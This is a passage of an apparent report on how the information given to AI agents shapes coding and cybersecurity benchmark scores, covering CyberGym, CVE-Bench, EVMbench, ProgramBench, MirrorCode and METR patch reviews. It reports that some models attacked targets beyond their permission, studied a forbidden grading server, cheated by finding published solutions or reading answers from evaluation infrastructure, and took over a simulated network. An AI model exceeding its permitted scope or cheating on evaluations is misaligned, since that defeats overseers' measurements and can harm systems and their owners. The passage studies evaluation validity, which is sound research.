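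At level 0, the agent may look for any flaw, but it gets credit only if its input crashes the faulty version and not the repaired one. If it finds a real flaw that nobody has fixed, both versions crash and it gets no credit. The low score therefore reflects both the difficulty of finding flaws and the difficulty of finding one that the repaired version fixes.

Extra information can also mislead. Ding and Wu compared the material for every CyberGym task with the flaw behind its original crash report, and judged 338 tasks (22.4%) inconsistent. In 110 of them, the description and the fix both concerned a different flaw. An agent that follows the description in such a task is working towards the wrong goal, and its result depends on whether the repaired version also fixes the flaw described. They also concluded that some of GLM-5.3's successful inputs triggered the wrong flaw or left too little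 evidence to tell. Without those inputs, the model's score would be 78.8%. Language models made many of these judgements, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Researchers disagree somewhat about which level is most realistic. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) prefers level 1, because a developer often has only the code and a bug report, and describes levels 2 and 3 as leaking parts of the solution. Wang and colleagues designed level 3 to represent the period when a fix is public, and attackers can read it, but many users haven't installed it. Providing the fix is a leak if the evaluator wants to know whether an agent can work from a bug report, but the fix is ordinary reference material if the evaluator wants to know how quickly attackers could make use of it.

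Agents can benefit from general guidance as well as from facts about a particular flaw. In *CyberFactory* (2026), the model GLM 5.2 solved 43.3% of its CyberGym tasks with an hour per task, and 46.5% with 15 minutes per task and a written guide to analysing flaws. The guide seems to have saved the model time, but its full effect is unknown without a run at equal time limits.

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 40 serious flaws in web applications. In the *zero-day* setting, the agent has to find the flaw without a description, while in the *one-day* setting it receives the public description. The paper's results for its best GPT-4o agents conflict. The abstract gives a maximum of 13%, but the main text gives 13% for zero-day and 25% for one-day. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists the original best results as at most 10.0% and 12.5%, which would be a difference of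 one task out of 40. These figures are too inconsistent to show how much the description helped.

AutoGPT, one of the three agent systems, did better without the description. According to Zhu and colleagues, it found easier flaws than the one described. CVE-Bench gives credit for any of eight kinds of successful attack, so an agent with no description can take whichever route it finds first, while a description can narrow its search to a harder one. CyberGym's grader is less flexible, which helps explain why missing information can lower scores there and occasionally raise them on CVE-Bench.

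CVE-Bench scores have also risen far above the original results. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists 93% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *CyberEvolver* warns against treating such figures as a controlled ranking, since developers run the benchmark differently. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex in the zero-day setting, without source code, on 34 of the 40 tasks.

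EVMbench, the benchmark of flaws in smart contracts, provides hints about where a flaw is. With these hints, success at exploiting flaws rose from 63% to 96%, and success at repairing them rose from 39% to 94%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. Peng and colleagues give the exploitation figures as 65.2% and 95.7%, and note that versions of the EVMbench paper differ slightly.

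A less detailed hint tells the agent which mechanism is broken. Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security* reports that GPT-5.3 repaired 93.9% of the flaws and exploited 73.8% with this hint. Knowing the mechanism apparently provided nearly all the benefit for repairs but only about a third for exploitation. The comparison is rough because the figures may not all come from the same model.

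Scores with and without a hint can give an estimate of how often the agent finds the flaw by itself. If a hint does nothing except reveal the flaw, then

score without hint = share of flaws found × score with hint

This gives 39/94, or about 41% of flaws found, for repairs and 63/96, or about 66%, for exploitation. The two estimates can differ because the repair and exploitation tasks cover different sets of flaws. Both are probably too low, since a good hint also helps with the work after a flaw is found.

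EVMbench concludes that finding flaws is the main obstacle. Peng and colleagues disagree, because in their set of recent attacks the agents found many of the flaws but exploited none. However, their exploitation runs gave the agents no hints, so an agent may have failed because it didn't find the flaw in that run. Repeating the runs on the same attacks with hints would be a better test. Peng and colleagues also observed other obstacles, such as agents giving up after failed transactions or not understanding how several contracts worked together.

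*AgentCyberRange* (2026) separates finding a flaw from exploiting it by varying how much the agent is told. For web applications, the agent gets only the site's address at the first level, a list of the vulnerable pages at the second, and the type of flaw on each page at the third. A large improvement from the first level to the second would suggest that the agent has trouble finding the right page, while a large improvement from the second to the third would suggest that it has trouble recognising the flaw.

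### Absent, unmentioned or forbidden

"The agent did not have the documentation" can describe three different situations.

| Condition | What the agent can do | How to read a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The material is absent | Remember, infer or experiment | The agent could not manage without it. |
| It is present, but nobody mentions it | Find it and use it | The agent may not have looked, or may not have seen that it mattered. |
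| It is present, but the rules forbid it | Use it only by breaking a rule | The agent may have failed because it obeyed. |

The test-writing study shows how much the second condition can matter. Qi and colleagues examined 200 passing tests that were not kill-complete and found that in 120 cases the missing information was already in the agent's copy of the project. In python-docx, a document library, many of the developers' tests load a prepared sample file. Among agents' tests for the same requirements, 81.8% of those that loaded a sample file were kill-complete, compared with 24.6% of those in which the agent built the document itself.

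The researchers then added a paragraph to the prompt telling agents to set up their tests with the project's own sample files and helper functions. On 231 requirements from two projects, the kill-complete rate rose by 6.1 to 15.0 points for the three models tested. Hiding all the surrounding code had lowered scores by no more than 3.7 points across the whole benchmark. The two figures cover different sets of projects, but they suggest that telling agents to use existing material can matter more than providing additional material. A report that lists only the files available to the agent omits the effect of such instructions.

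Forbidden material differs from absent material because the agent can still use it. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that models that had the tests but were told not to use them scored about as well as models with no such instruction. Forbidden material can also distract an agent that gains nothing from it. CVE-Bench prohibits attacks on the server that grades the results, but Zhu and colleagues found that some agents still spent their limited steps studying that server instead of the web application.

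Newer models differ greatly in how often they respect such limits. OpenAI built an evaluation in which the agent faces a difficult or impossible security task and could go beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. If forbidden material would help with a task, a model that obeys can score lower than an equally capable one that doesn't. Removing the material would eliminate that disadvantage.

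A prohibition also needs a clear scope. In ProgramBench, the judges could not agree on whether the ban on looking up source code covered public API documentation.

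## Rebuilding programs with tests hidden and with tests shown

ProgramBench and MirrorCode give agents nearly the same task of rebuilding a program from its documentation and a copy they can run but not read. Neither gives agents internet access. ProgramBench hides all its tests, while MirrorCode shows about two thirds of them and lets agents score their work on those at any time.

When Meta released ProgramBench in May 2026, no model tested, including Claude Opus 4.7, fully solved any of its 200 tasks. The full version of MirrorCode came out the next month, following a preliminary report, and Opus 4.7 solved 56% of its tasks. MirrorCode's visible tests may explain some of the gap, but the two benchmarks also differ in their programs, budgets and harnesses, and a critic of ProgramBench argues that some of its tasks are practically impossible.

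### How ProgramBench makes its tests

Yang and colleagues started from public projects that compile into a single runnable program, mostly written in Rust, Go, C or C++. The smallest has 212 lines of code, the largest has 2.7 million, and the median is 8,635.

The projects' own tests were mostly unsuitable because they call particular functions inside the program, which a rebuilt version may not have. The team therefore had an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 write tests that only run the finished program and check what it prints, which files it produces and whether it reports an error. One test for the compression tool zstd compresses a file, changes a single byte of the result, and checks that the program detects the damage, by whatever method.

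The process has four steps:

1. The test-writing agent studies the program, its source code, its documentation and its existing tests. It keeps any existing tests that check the program from outside. These make up about a fifth of the final collection.
2. It writes new tests, measures which lines of the source code they cause to run, and writes more tests for the lines they miss.
3. An automatic checker flags weak tests, such as one that checks only that the program exited without an error. The agent then revises them.
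4. The pipeline discards any test that the original program does not pass every time, and any test that a dummy program passes.

A dummy program passed 18.5% of a task's tests on average without the checker and 3.7% with it. Four leading models scored 20 to 30 points lower on the stricter tests, but their order stayed the same. The search for unreached code also produced many more tests. A single request for a complete test suite yielded about 28 tests per program, whereas the final benchmark has a median of 770 and a range of 224 to 14,645.

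Agents receive the images, recordings and other special files that the tests use, but not files in common text formats. An agent rebuilding the PHP interpreter, for example, gets no sample PHP scripts, on the grounds that a programmer could write some.

Each run allows 1,000 steps and six hours. The table gives the launch results for five of the nine models, none of which solved a task.

| Model | Average share of tests passed | Tasks with at least 95% of tests passed | Average cost per task |
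|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.0% | 2.5% | $11.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.2% | 3.0% | $3.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.5% | 1.6% | $27.09 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3% | 0.0% | $0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.6% | 0.0% | $1.51 |

Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026), an interview with ProgramBench's lead author John Yang, reports that the number of fully solved tasks rose above zero a week after the release, when GPT-5.5 solved one.

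### What MirrorCode shows the agent

Epoch AI and METR developed MirrorCode. Its 25 programs include Unix utilities, language interpreters, and tools for bioinformatics and cryptography. Each has hundreds to thousands of tests, some taken from the program's own test suite, some drawn from real-world data, and some generated with the help of language models. An agent solves a task only if its program prints exactly what the original prints on every test.

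According to Epoch AI, the agent gets example test inputs and a tool that runs its code on the visible tests without ending the attempt. The evaluator hides an average of 34% of the tests, so a program that only stores the answers to the visible tests will fail. The evaluator scores submissions on a separate system that doesn't contain the original program, so a wrapper around that program won't work. Epoch AI also explicitly told agents to cheat, and none succeeded against the current harness.

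In most coding benchmarks, an agent learns the right answers from the visible tests. An agent with a working copy of the program can already get the right answer for any input by running it, so it learns from the visible tests which inputs matter. A ProgramBench agent can also compare its program with the original as often as it likes, but it has to think of the inputs itself.

MirrorCode's budgets are much larger. In the launch results, most attempts could use up to a billion tokens, with no time limit. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes one attempt that ran for 19 days without human help and cost $2,600. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251.

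Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer working without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild gotree, and months for the hardest programs. Yang and colleagues guess that an average ProgramBench task would take a human days to months, though they did no formal study with human programmers. A full human attempt would be the best evidence that a task is solvable, but it is expensive to arrange for a task that takes weeks.

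The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode task* reports the other launch scores as 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. No model solved any of the largest programs, though failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests.

Epoch AI's continuing leaderboard drops the small programs and runs the other 15 in two programming languages each, usually Go and Ada, with three attempts per task. Each attempt can use up to 10 billion tokens and seven days. Epoch AI warns against comparing these scores with the launch results and says the benchmark is not fully solved. The launch scores of both benchmarks come from models that are now several generations old, so they are more useful for comparing the two designs than for judging current agents.

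### Whether every ProgramBench task can be solved

*Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that some tests require behaviour that an agent has no sensible way to discover. Its example is seqtk, a genetic sequence toolkit that Yang and colleagues rate as easy. According to the post, the tests use two subcommands that aren't mentioned in the documentation given to the tested agent, including `kfreq`, which counts short stretches of a sequence. The post adds that the agent that wrote the tests knew these subcommands were undocumented.

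Yang and colleagues report auditing all 200 tasks for this problem and finding no test that used an option or subcommand missing from the documentation. The seqtk example contradicts that result unless the program's help text or a file in the agent's folder mentions the two commands. A single exception would not show that such tests are common, but it would make it harder to rely on a count of zero across 248,853 tests.

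The paper also argues that the design makes the tasks solvable. Every test runs the program, and the agent can run the same program with the same input to see the result the test expects. The agent can therefore get the correct result for any input it tries, but it may have no way of knowing which inputs to try. Yang and colleagues concede this for behaviour that no document or help text reveals, which they call "borderline impossible to discover". The two sides therefore largely agree about what would make a test unfair, but disagree about whether ProgramBench contains any unfair tests.

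An agent may be able to discover a hidden command in principle but not within the time limit. For a rough calculation, suppose that seqtk starts in two milliseconds and that the agent keeps all 20 of its processors busy. Trying all of the roughly 11.9 million five-letter names, such as `kfreq`, would take about 20 minutes. Trying all the six-letter names would take 8.6 hours, which is over the limit, and the ten-letter names would take more than four centuries. The hidden command would be equally observable in all three cases. A good programmer would not normally do even the 20-minute search, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that tests of this kind could encourage unintelligent probing.

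Most hard tests are probably less extreme. A program might, for example, cut off any line longer than 4,096 characters. The test-writing agent can see that limit in the source code and has a reason to test it, since it is trying to make every line of code run. The agent rebuilding the program will find the limit only if it tries a very long line. A careful programmer might well do that, so the test is difficult but reasonable. Whether a test is fair depends on how much searching it takes to find the behaviour, not only on whether the behaviour can be observed.

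Judging from the run records, agents seem to have missed a great deal that they could have found. Claude Opus 4.7 used a median of 157 commands per task, and about 23% of its actions ran or inspected the original program, which is roughly 35 commands for a program with hundreds of tests. GPT-5.4 used a median of 17 commands, of which perhaps four to six examined the original. These counts understate the exploration somewhat, because one command can run a program many times. Still, the best models failed about half of all tests, which is too many for a few obscure subcommands to explain.

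The fourth step of the process that Yang and colleagues describe discards tests that the original program fails, and these ignored tests do not count. One task's list marks 79 tests, about 10%, as ignored for this reason, which a commenter on the LessWrong post takes as a sign of bad test generation. The ignored tests do suggest that the test writer often made mistakes that needed filtering, and the filter can't detect an unfair test that the original program passes.

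Yang told Snorkel AI that people also called SWE-bench impossible when it came out. Agents now pass nearly all of SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI's audit found many flawed tasks in it. A benchmark can therefore be much more solvable than it first appears and still contain tasks that no agent could pass without luck or memorization.

### What it takes to pass every test

Both benchmarks count a task as solved only if the agent's program passes every test. With hundreds of tests, this rule turns small differences in quality into very large differences in score.

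Suppose that a program has the same small chance *p* of failing each of *n* tests, and that the tests are independent. Its chance of passing them all is

(1 − p)^n

The table applies this formula to ProgramBench's smallest, median and largest test suites.

| Chance of failing each test | 224 tests | 770 tests | 14,645 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 98% | 93% | 23% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 46% | 1 in 2.3 million |
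| 1% | 11% | 0.04% | Practically zero |

With 770 tests, a program that gets 99.9% of cases right has a 46% chance of passing every test, while one that gets 99% right has a 0.04% chance. A user might hardly notice the difference between the two programs. For programs of the same quality, the chance of a full pass also varies widely with the number of tests the evaluator happened to generate.

Real tests are not independent, which makes the rule less harsh. The calculation with independent tests is therefore closer to a worst case than to a forecast. If a program lacks a feature, the tests of that feature tend to fail together. Suppose the 770 tests form 77 groups of ten, and each group passes or fails as a unit. A program that fails 1% of the groups on average still fails 1% of the tests, but its chance of passing every test is 0.99^77, or 46%.

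Under this rule, a single unfair test written by the evaluator also makes a task unsolvable. If one test in 10,000 is unfair, the first row of the table gives the chance that a task contains no unfair tests. About 7% of tasks with 770 tests would then be unsolvable, as would 77% of tasks as large as the biggest one. Nobody has measured the real rate, but the example shows why an audit must be extremely thorough to support a claim that every task is solvable.

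ProgramBench's secondary measure requires a program to pass only 95% of its tests, so a program with 770 tests can fail 38 of them. Failing the tests for two undocumented subcommands would usually stay within that limit, but Opus 4.7 reached 95% on only six of the 200 tasks (3%). Unfair tests plausibly explain some of the missing full passes, but they are a poor explanation for the low scores in general.

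gotree shows the same rule at work in MirrorCode. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed one edge case in a rarely used command for editing dates. Strictly speaking, no agent solved the task, though Epoch AI considers the result nearly perfect and describes Opus 4.7 as having solved it.

Visible tests make a full pass more likely even if they give the agent no information about the hidden ones. If a program has a 1% chance of failing each of 770 independent tests, its probability of passing them all is 0.04%. If the agent can see 66% of the tests and repairs every failure it sees, only the other 262 can still fail, and the probability of a full pass rises to about 7%. In practice it should rise further, because a repair made for a visible test often fixes hidden cases too.

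Visible tests can also help agents find undocumented features. If the evaluator holds back a random 34% of tests, a feature with one test has a 66% chance of appearing among the visible ones, and a feature with three tests has a 96% chance. If ProgramBench had shown its agents two thirds of the seqtk tests, they would very probably have seen both disputed subcommands in use.

*Is ProgramBench Impossible?* recommends test feedback for similar reasons, but notes that agents may hard-code the answers. It also proposes giving important tests more weight than obscure ones. This would keep one rare case from deciding the result, but someone would have to judge which tests are important. A commenter suggests replacing the fixed list of tests with a second model that sees both programs' source code and searches for an input on which they differ. The agent would succeed if the second model found no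 such input, so its score would depend on how good that model was.

### Other reasons for the gap

The 56-point difference between Opus 4.7's two launch scores is not a measurement of what visible tests are worth, because too much else changed.

| | ProgramBench | MirrorCode |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 200, selected by simple criteria | 25, selected as feasible |
| Tests the agent can see | None | About 66% |
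| Budget at launch | 1,000 steps and six hours | A billion tokens for most programs, no time limit |
| Harness | A minimal agent that issues shell commands | An agent with a shell, a file editor and a scoring tool |
| Programming language | The agent chooses | The evaluator assigns |
| Rule for a solved task | Every test passes | Every test passes, including held-out ones |
| Claude Opus 4.7 at launch | 0% | 56% |

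Opus 4.7's gotree run cost 66 times as much as its average ProgramBench run. Yet in 98.1% of ProgramBench runs, the agent chose to submit its program before reaching a time or step limit. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, reaching the six-hour limit on 29 of its 200 tasks. Yang and colleagues conclude that the limits did not artificially hold models back. They also found only a weak correlation (0.27) between the number of model calls in a run and the share of tests passed.

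Those findings cover agents that stopped after a few dollars' worth of work, so they don't show how well the same agents would do if they were kept working for 14 hours. A visible failing test can keep an agent working. In the Angular experiment by Ma and colleagues, Claude worked much longer when it could run the tests. An agent without tests has to decide for itself when a program is finished, and ProgramBench agents seem to have stopped too early. Some of MirrorCode's extra spending may therefore be an effect of showing the tests. If so, adjusting for cost when comparing the two benchmarks would remove part of that effect.

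Harness differences are harder to assess. MirrorCode's harness condenses the earlier part of a long run so that an agent can continue after filling the model's context window (the amount of text the model can consider at once), which matters in runs that last for days. ProgramBench uses a simple harness so that differences in score reflect the models, but models may not perform at their best with a simple harness.

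How well the documentation defines a program's behaviour probably matters more than the program's size. MirrorCode's gotree is nearly twice the size of ProgramBench's median program, and Opus 4.7 passed an average of only 73.8% of tests even on the 28 ProgramBench tasks rated easy. Epoch AI states that its MirrorCode tasks contain enough information to be fair. Yang and colleagues decided against selecting ProgramBench's programs on this basis because they found the line between meaningful behaviour and an accident of the code too subjective. They treat whatever the original program consistently does as the specification, which would include its bugs.

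MirrorCode and ProgramBench formally use the same rule for counting a task as solved. A different passing mark would change the size of the gap between their results, but this cannot explain the whole gap either. Failed MirrorCode attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests, while Opus 4.7 passed an average of 51% on ProgramBench.

A direct experiment would keep the programs, harness and budget fixed and change only what the agent sees. An evaluator could run MirrorCode without the example inputs and the scoring tool, or show ProgramBench agents a random two thirds of each test suite. Comparing those ProgramBench agents with agents shown no tests, using the held-out third to score both, would isolate the effect of seeing tests. If the agents with visible tests worked longer, the evaluator should count that as part of the effect, and could run a third group without tests, instructed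 to keep working until the budget ran out.

### Programs the model may remember

Both benchmarks use well-known public programs, so a model may have seen the original source code in training. *Thoughts on ProgramBench Part 1* (nickcheng0921, 2026) describes a small rerun of ProgramBench in which a DeepSeek model wrote the original authors' names into its code. Under ProgramBench's prompt, agents must work only from what they observe, even if they recognise the program. A model that remembers seqtk and ignores this instruction could use `kfreq` without discovering it.

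Yang and colleagues required agents to use a different programming language from the original, to make remembered code less useful. If agents had mainly been copying from memory, their scores should have dropped. Scores did fall meaningfully for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but the three GPT models each improved by 4.2%, and the other four models stayed about the same.

The improvement is less informative than it looks. None of the original programs is written mainly in Python, and GPT-5.4 had already used Python for 79% of its solutions, so the new rule can have changed the language in at most about a fifth of its runs. If 4.2% means percentage points, those runs would have to improve by about 20 points on average to produce the whole gain. Yang and colleagues suggest that models are poor at choosing languages that suit them, but for GPT-5.4 some of the gain may be ordinary variation between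 runs.

The drop for the two Opus models also has more than one explanation. They wrote most of their solutions in languages such as Rust and Go, so the rule often forced them to switch. They may have lost access to remembered code, or they may write worse programs in the other language. Switching also does not remove every kind of memory, because a model that remembers what a program does in unusual cases can use that knowledge in any language.

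Epoch AI screened MirrorCode's programs for signs of memorisation. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs, which suggests that a model can do the task without remembering the code. They also failed to rebuild some programs that did show signs, which shows that remembering some of the code isn't enough. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results but may have contributed. It keeps three of the 25 programs private, but three is too few to estimate precisely how much the public ones inflate a score.

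### ProgramBench Vetted

Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* keeps ProgramBench's hidden tests and tries to fix their defects. Vetto audited the released benchmark, found recurring problems, and built a new set of 50 tasks. The agent still gets a program's documentation and can run the program but not read it. Vetto uses the original harness in its default configuration.

One problem was duplicated tests. Suppose that 200 of a program's 770 tests check the same help screen in slightly different ways. An agent that reproduces only the help screen would pass 26% of the tests. Vetto uses up to 15 separate agent runs, spread over five models, to write tests for each program, and then merges tests that check the same behaviour. This should make the average share of tests passed more meaningful, but it has little effect on the number of fully solved tasks, because a program that passes one copy of a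 test will normally pass the others.

Unfair tests and leaks matter more for full passes. Vetto uses one group of agents to look for unfair tests and for traces of the source code in the tested agent's folder, and a second group to fix the problems found. Other agents try to cheat. Human reviewers handle unclear cases and decide which tasks to accept. These checks could remove tests like the disputed ones for seqtk, although the reviewers still have to judge what an agent can reasonably discover.

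Vetto argues that contamination is less of a problem for this kind of task than it might seem, because a model that has read a program's source code may be unable to recall it when shown only the program's behaviour. It compares this to the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on a statement such as "A is B" often fails to answer questions that start from B. This is only an analogy, and it applies less well when the help text includes the program's name.

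ProgramBench Vetted could help explain the gap in scores between the original ProgramBench and MirrorCode. If the same agents solved many more of Vetto's tasks while the tests stayed hidden, unfair tests would be a more likely cause of ProgramBench's low scores. But Vetto also selected new programs, so evaluators would learn more from repairing the original 200 tasks and running the same agents before and after the repairs.

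## What a score can claim under each condition

Claude Opus 4.7's launch scores of 0% on ProgramBench and 56% on MirrorCode can both be accurate, but neither measures how well the model writes software in general. A general claim based on either score needs an argument that accounts for what the agent could see.

### From a score to a claim

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI benchmarks existed, because nobody can check directly whether a personality test is right. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies psychologists' ideas to language models. Benchmark developers start with a *phenomenon*, the ability they care about. They choose a *task* to represent it, score the task with a *metric*, and use the result to support a *claim*. Citing Samuel Messick, a theorist of educational testing, Bean and colleagues treat construct validity as an overall judgement based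 on several narrower ones, such as whether the tasks cover the important parts of the ability and whether the score predicts performance in real settings.

Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence that their benchmark was valid. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies published on their own.

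For agents, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, divide the argument into two conditions:

- *Task validity* holds when an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability that the developers want to measure.
- *Outcome validity* holds when the grader reports success if and only if the agent has solved the task.

Without task validity, an agent that lacks the ability being tested may pass by using a shortcut, or an agent that has it may face an impossible task. Without outcome validity, the grader accepts wrong solutions or rejects correct ones. Decisions about what to hide mostly affect task validity, since hiding the reference solution removes a shortcut and hiding a requirement can make the task impossible.

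Zhu and colleagues built the Agentic Benchmark Checklist from the two conditions, added a third part on reporting, and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in their reporting. In τ-bench, which simulates customer service, some airline requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. For these requests, the grader checks only that the agent left the bookings unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o. OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, instead underestimated a leading agent. Websites had changed since the benchmark's release, which broke 13 of its 46 browser tasks and lowered the agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 points.

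A benchmark can meet both conditions and still not support a broad claim, because it may measure a narrower ability than its publisher advertises. One check is to compare it with other benchmarks. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), scores on benchmarks of the same ability should agree with each other (*convergent validity*) and agree less with scores on benchmarks of other abilities (*discriminant validity*). The three models that scored about the same on DeepSWE scored far apart on SRE-Bench, where they had no source code, which is a reason to doubt that both benchmarks measure a single "coding ability". Agreement can also be misleading, because two benchmarks built from the same public projects may rank models alike if the models have memorized both.

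### Five common conditions

The last column of the table gives the likely error if someone reads the score as the share of tasks the agent can solve by its own work.

| Information condition | Claim the score supports | Claim it does not support | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests hidden, full specification | The agent can build what a detailed specification describes. | It can work out what users need from a vague report. | Small if the text and tests are sound; too high if the text gives the solution away or the tests are weak |
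| Tests hidden, thin specification | The agent sometimes meets a project's expectations from a short report. | It lacks the skill for the tasks it failed. | Too low, and by more for some models than others |
| Some tests shown, others held out | The agent can work from a test suite and write code that also handles other inputs. | It would do as well without the tests. | Fairly small; too high if the held-out tests closely resemble the visible ones |
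| All grading tests shown | The agent can make code pass a given test suite. | The code works on inputs outside the suite. | Too high |
| Open network | The agent can deliver a result with the public web to draw on. | It can solve a problem that has no published answer. | Too high wherever answers are online |

These directions are only defaults. With a thin specification, for example, weak tests can push the score up while unstated requirements push it down.

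Published runs often combine conditions. In Cursor's standard harness, the tests were hidden from Claude Opus 4.8, but it had a detailed specification and ways to look up the answer. Its 87.1% on SWE-bench Pro fairly measures how often it can produce a passing fix for an old public bug by any available means. The 73.0% from the strict harness is closer to how often it can write the fix itself.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gives an idea of how large the error can be with an open network. Kouremetis tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three different prompts and audited every run. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched for published solutions, and others read the answers from the evaluation's own infrastructure, which blocking web access would not have prevented. As with the flagged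 answers on BrowseComp, counting every cheated pass as a failure probably understates ability.

### Choosing a coding tool

A company buying a coding agent wants to know how much useful work the agent will do for its programmers, so the trial should match their working conditions. If the programmers have a test suite, internal documentation and web access, the agent should have them too, even if it then looks up published fixes.

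Public benchmark scores are a poor basis for deciding how to use a coding agent. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) imagines an engineering director who reorganises a team after seeing "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a vendor's presentation. The benchmark's tasks have defects, and the director would also be assuming that a patch that passes the tests is ready to use.

METR tested that assumption in August 2025 on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours each on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked without seeing the maintainers' tests and passed all of them in 38% of its runs (±19 percentage points). METR's staff then read 15 of the patches, including four that had passed, and found that none was ready to merge.

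None of the four passing patches included adequate tests. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one did not implement the main function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch acceptable, about a third of the time a maintainer had taken to do the whole job. If that is right, the patches would still save a lot of time, but the estimate is based on only four patches and on the judgement of people who did not maintain the projects. Both projects also have unusually high standards.

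METR's larger study of March 2026, which found the 24-point gap between maintainers' approval and the automated score, fixed several of these weaknesses. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, covering 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, without being told which patches came from people. METR concluded that, even after adjusting for rejected human patches, maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some of these patches broke other code or did not fix the bug.

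The maintainers in the second study were told to ignore missing tests, the one fault that all four passing patches had in the earlier study. The second study was more lenient in that respect, but the gap was still large.

The stricter standard also changes METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when the automated grader judged its work and about 8 minutes when maintainers did. Sonnet 4.5 was the newest model in the study, so these figures can't be applied to current tools.

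METR does not present the gap as a limit on what the models could do. The agents submitted once and got no comments, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after review. Withheld review comments are part of the information condition, as are withheld test results. A company could give the agent its contribution rules and a round or two of review, then measure how much programmer time each merged change takes. That would answer the buyer's question more directly than a pass rate does.

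### Looking for a dangerous ability

Developers also use coding scores to decide whether a model is safe to release. In 2024, OpenAI described autonomous software engineering as a key part of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for tracking and handling dangerous capabilities. In its audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, which are arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy.

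When a developer uses a score to decide whether a model is safe to release, overestimates and underestimates have very different consequences. A score that is too high may lead to a delayed release or unnecessary safeguards. Unsolvable tasks make scores too low, which can make a dangerous ability look absent, and the developer may then release the model without protection.

Suppose a developer will add safeguards if a model can carry out at least half of a certain class of attacks. The model can carry out 60%, but a quarter of the test tasks are unsolvable, so it scores about 45% and the developer wrongly omits the safeguards. A buyer could still use the same test to choose between this model and a rival that can carry out 50% of the attacks. The models would score about 45% and 37.5%, so the buyer would choose the better one, provided that neither model passes the unsolvable tasks by reproducing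 memorized answers.

A safety assessor therefore needs positive evidence that each task can be solved. Zhu and colleagues recommend using an automatic solver to complete the task and looking closely at odd results in trial runs, since agents that keep failing an easy task may be facing an impossible one. The assessor can also give the agent more help than usual, such as hints, visible tests and better tools. Failure with this help on tasks known to be solvable is much stronger evidence that the agent lacks the ability. Success with this help is weaker evidence of what the agent can do alone.

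If a model recalls a working attack from its training data, an attacker can still use that attack. Contamination therefore inflates the score only when the score is used to claim that the model can find new flaws.

Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong defences. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, took over the network in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

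Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a router error gave the agents more access than AISI intended. The error let them fake connections from inside the network and reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, though they still had no login credentials. The result therefore supports the claim that these models can take over such a network from a position inside it, but doesn't establish that they could have got in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

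Other conditions made the task easier than a real attack. No human defenders were watching, and AISI had switched off a Windows security feature that did not work in the simulation. But a larger budget, better tools or human guidance might have improved the results, which AISI regards as a minimum, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Nobody can combine these effects into one corrected score.

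Zero Energy also had no deliberately planted way in. On their own, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures could have meant that the model was too weak or that the network had no usable weakness. The Astra models' success showed that a route existed, at least from the mistaken starting point, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failures there are evidence about its ability. The corrected version will raise the same doubt, and if every model fails from the outside, AISI will need another way to find out whether an attacker could have succeeded.

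### What evaluators should publish

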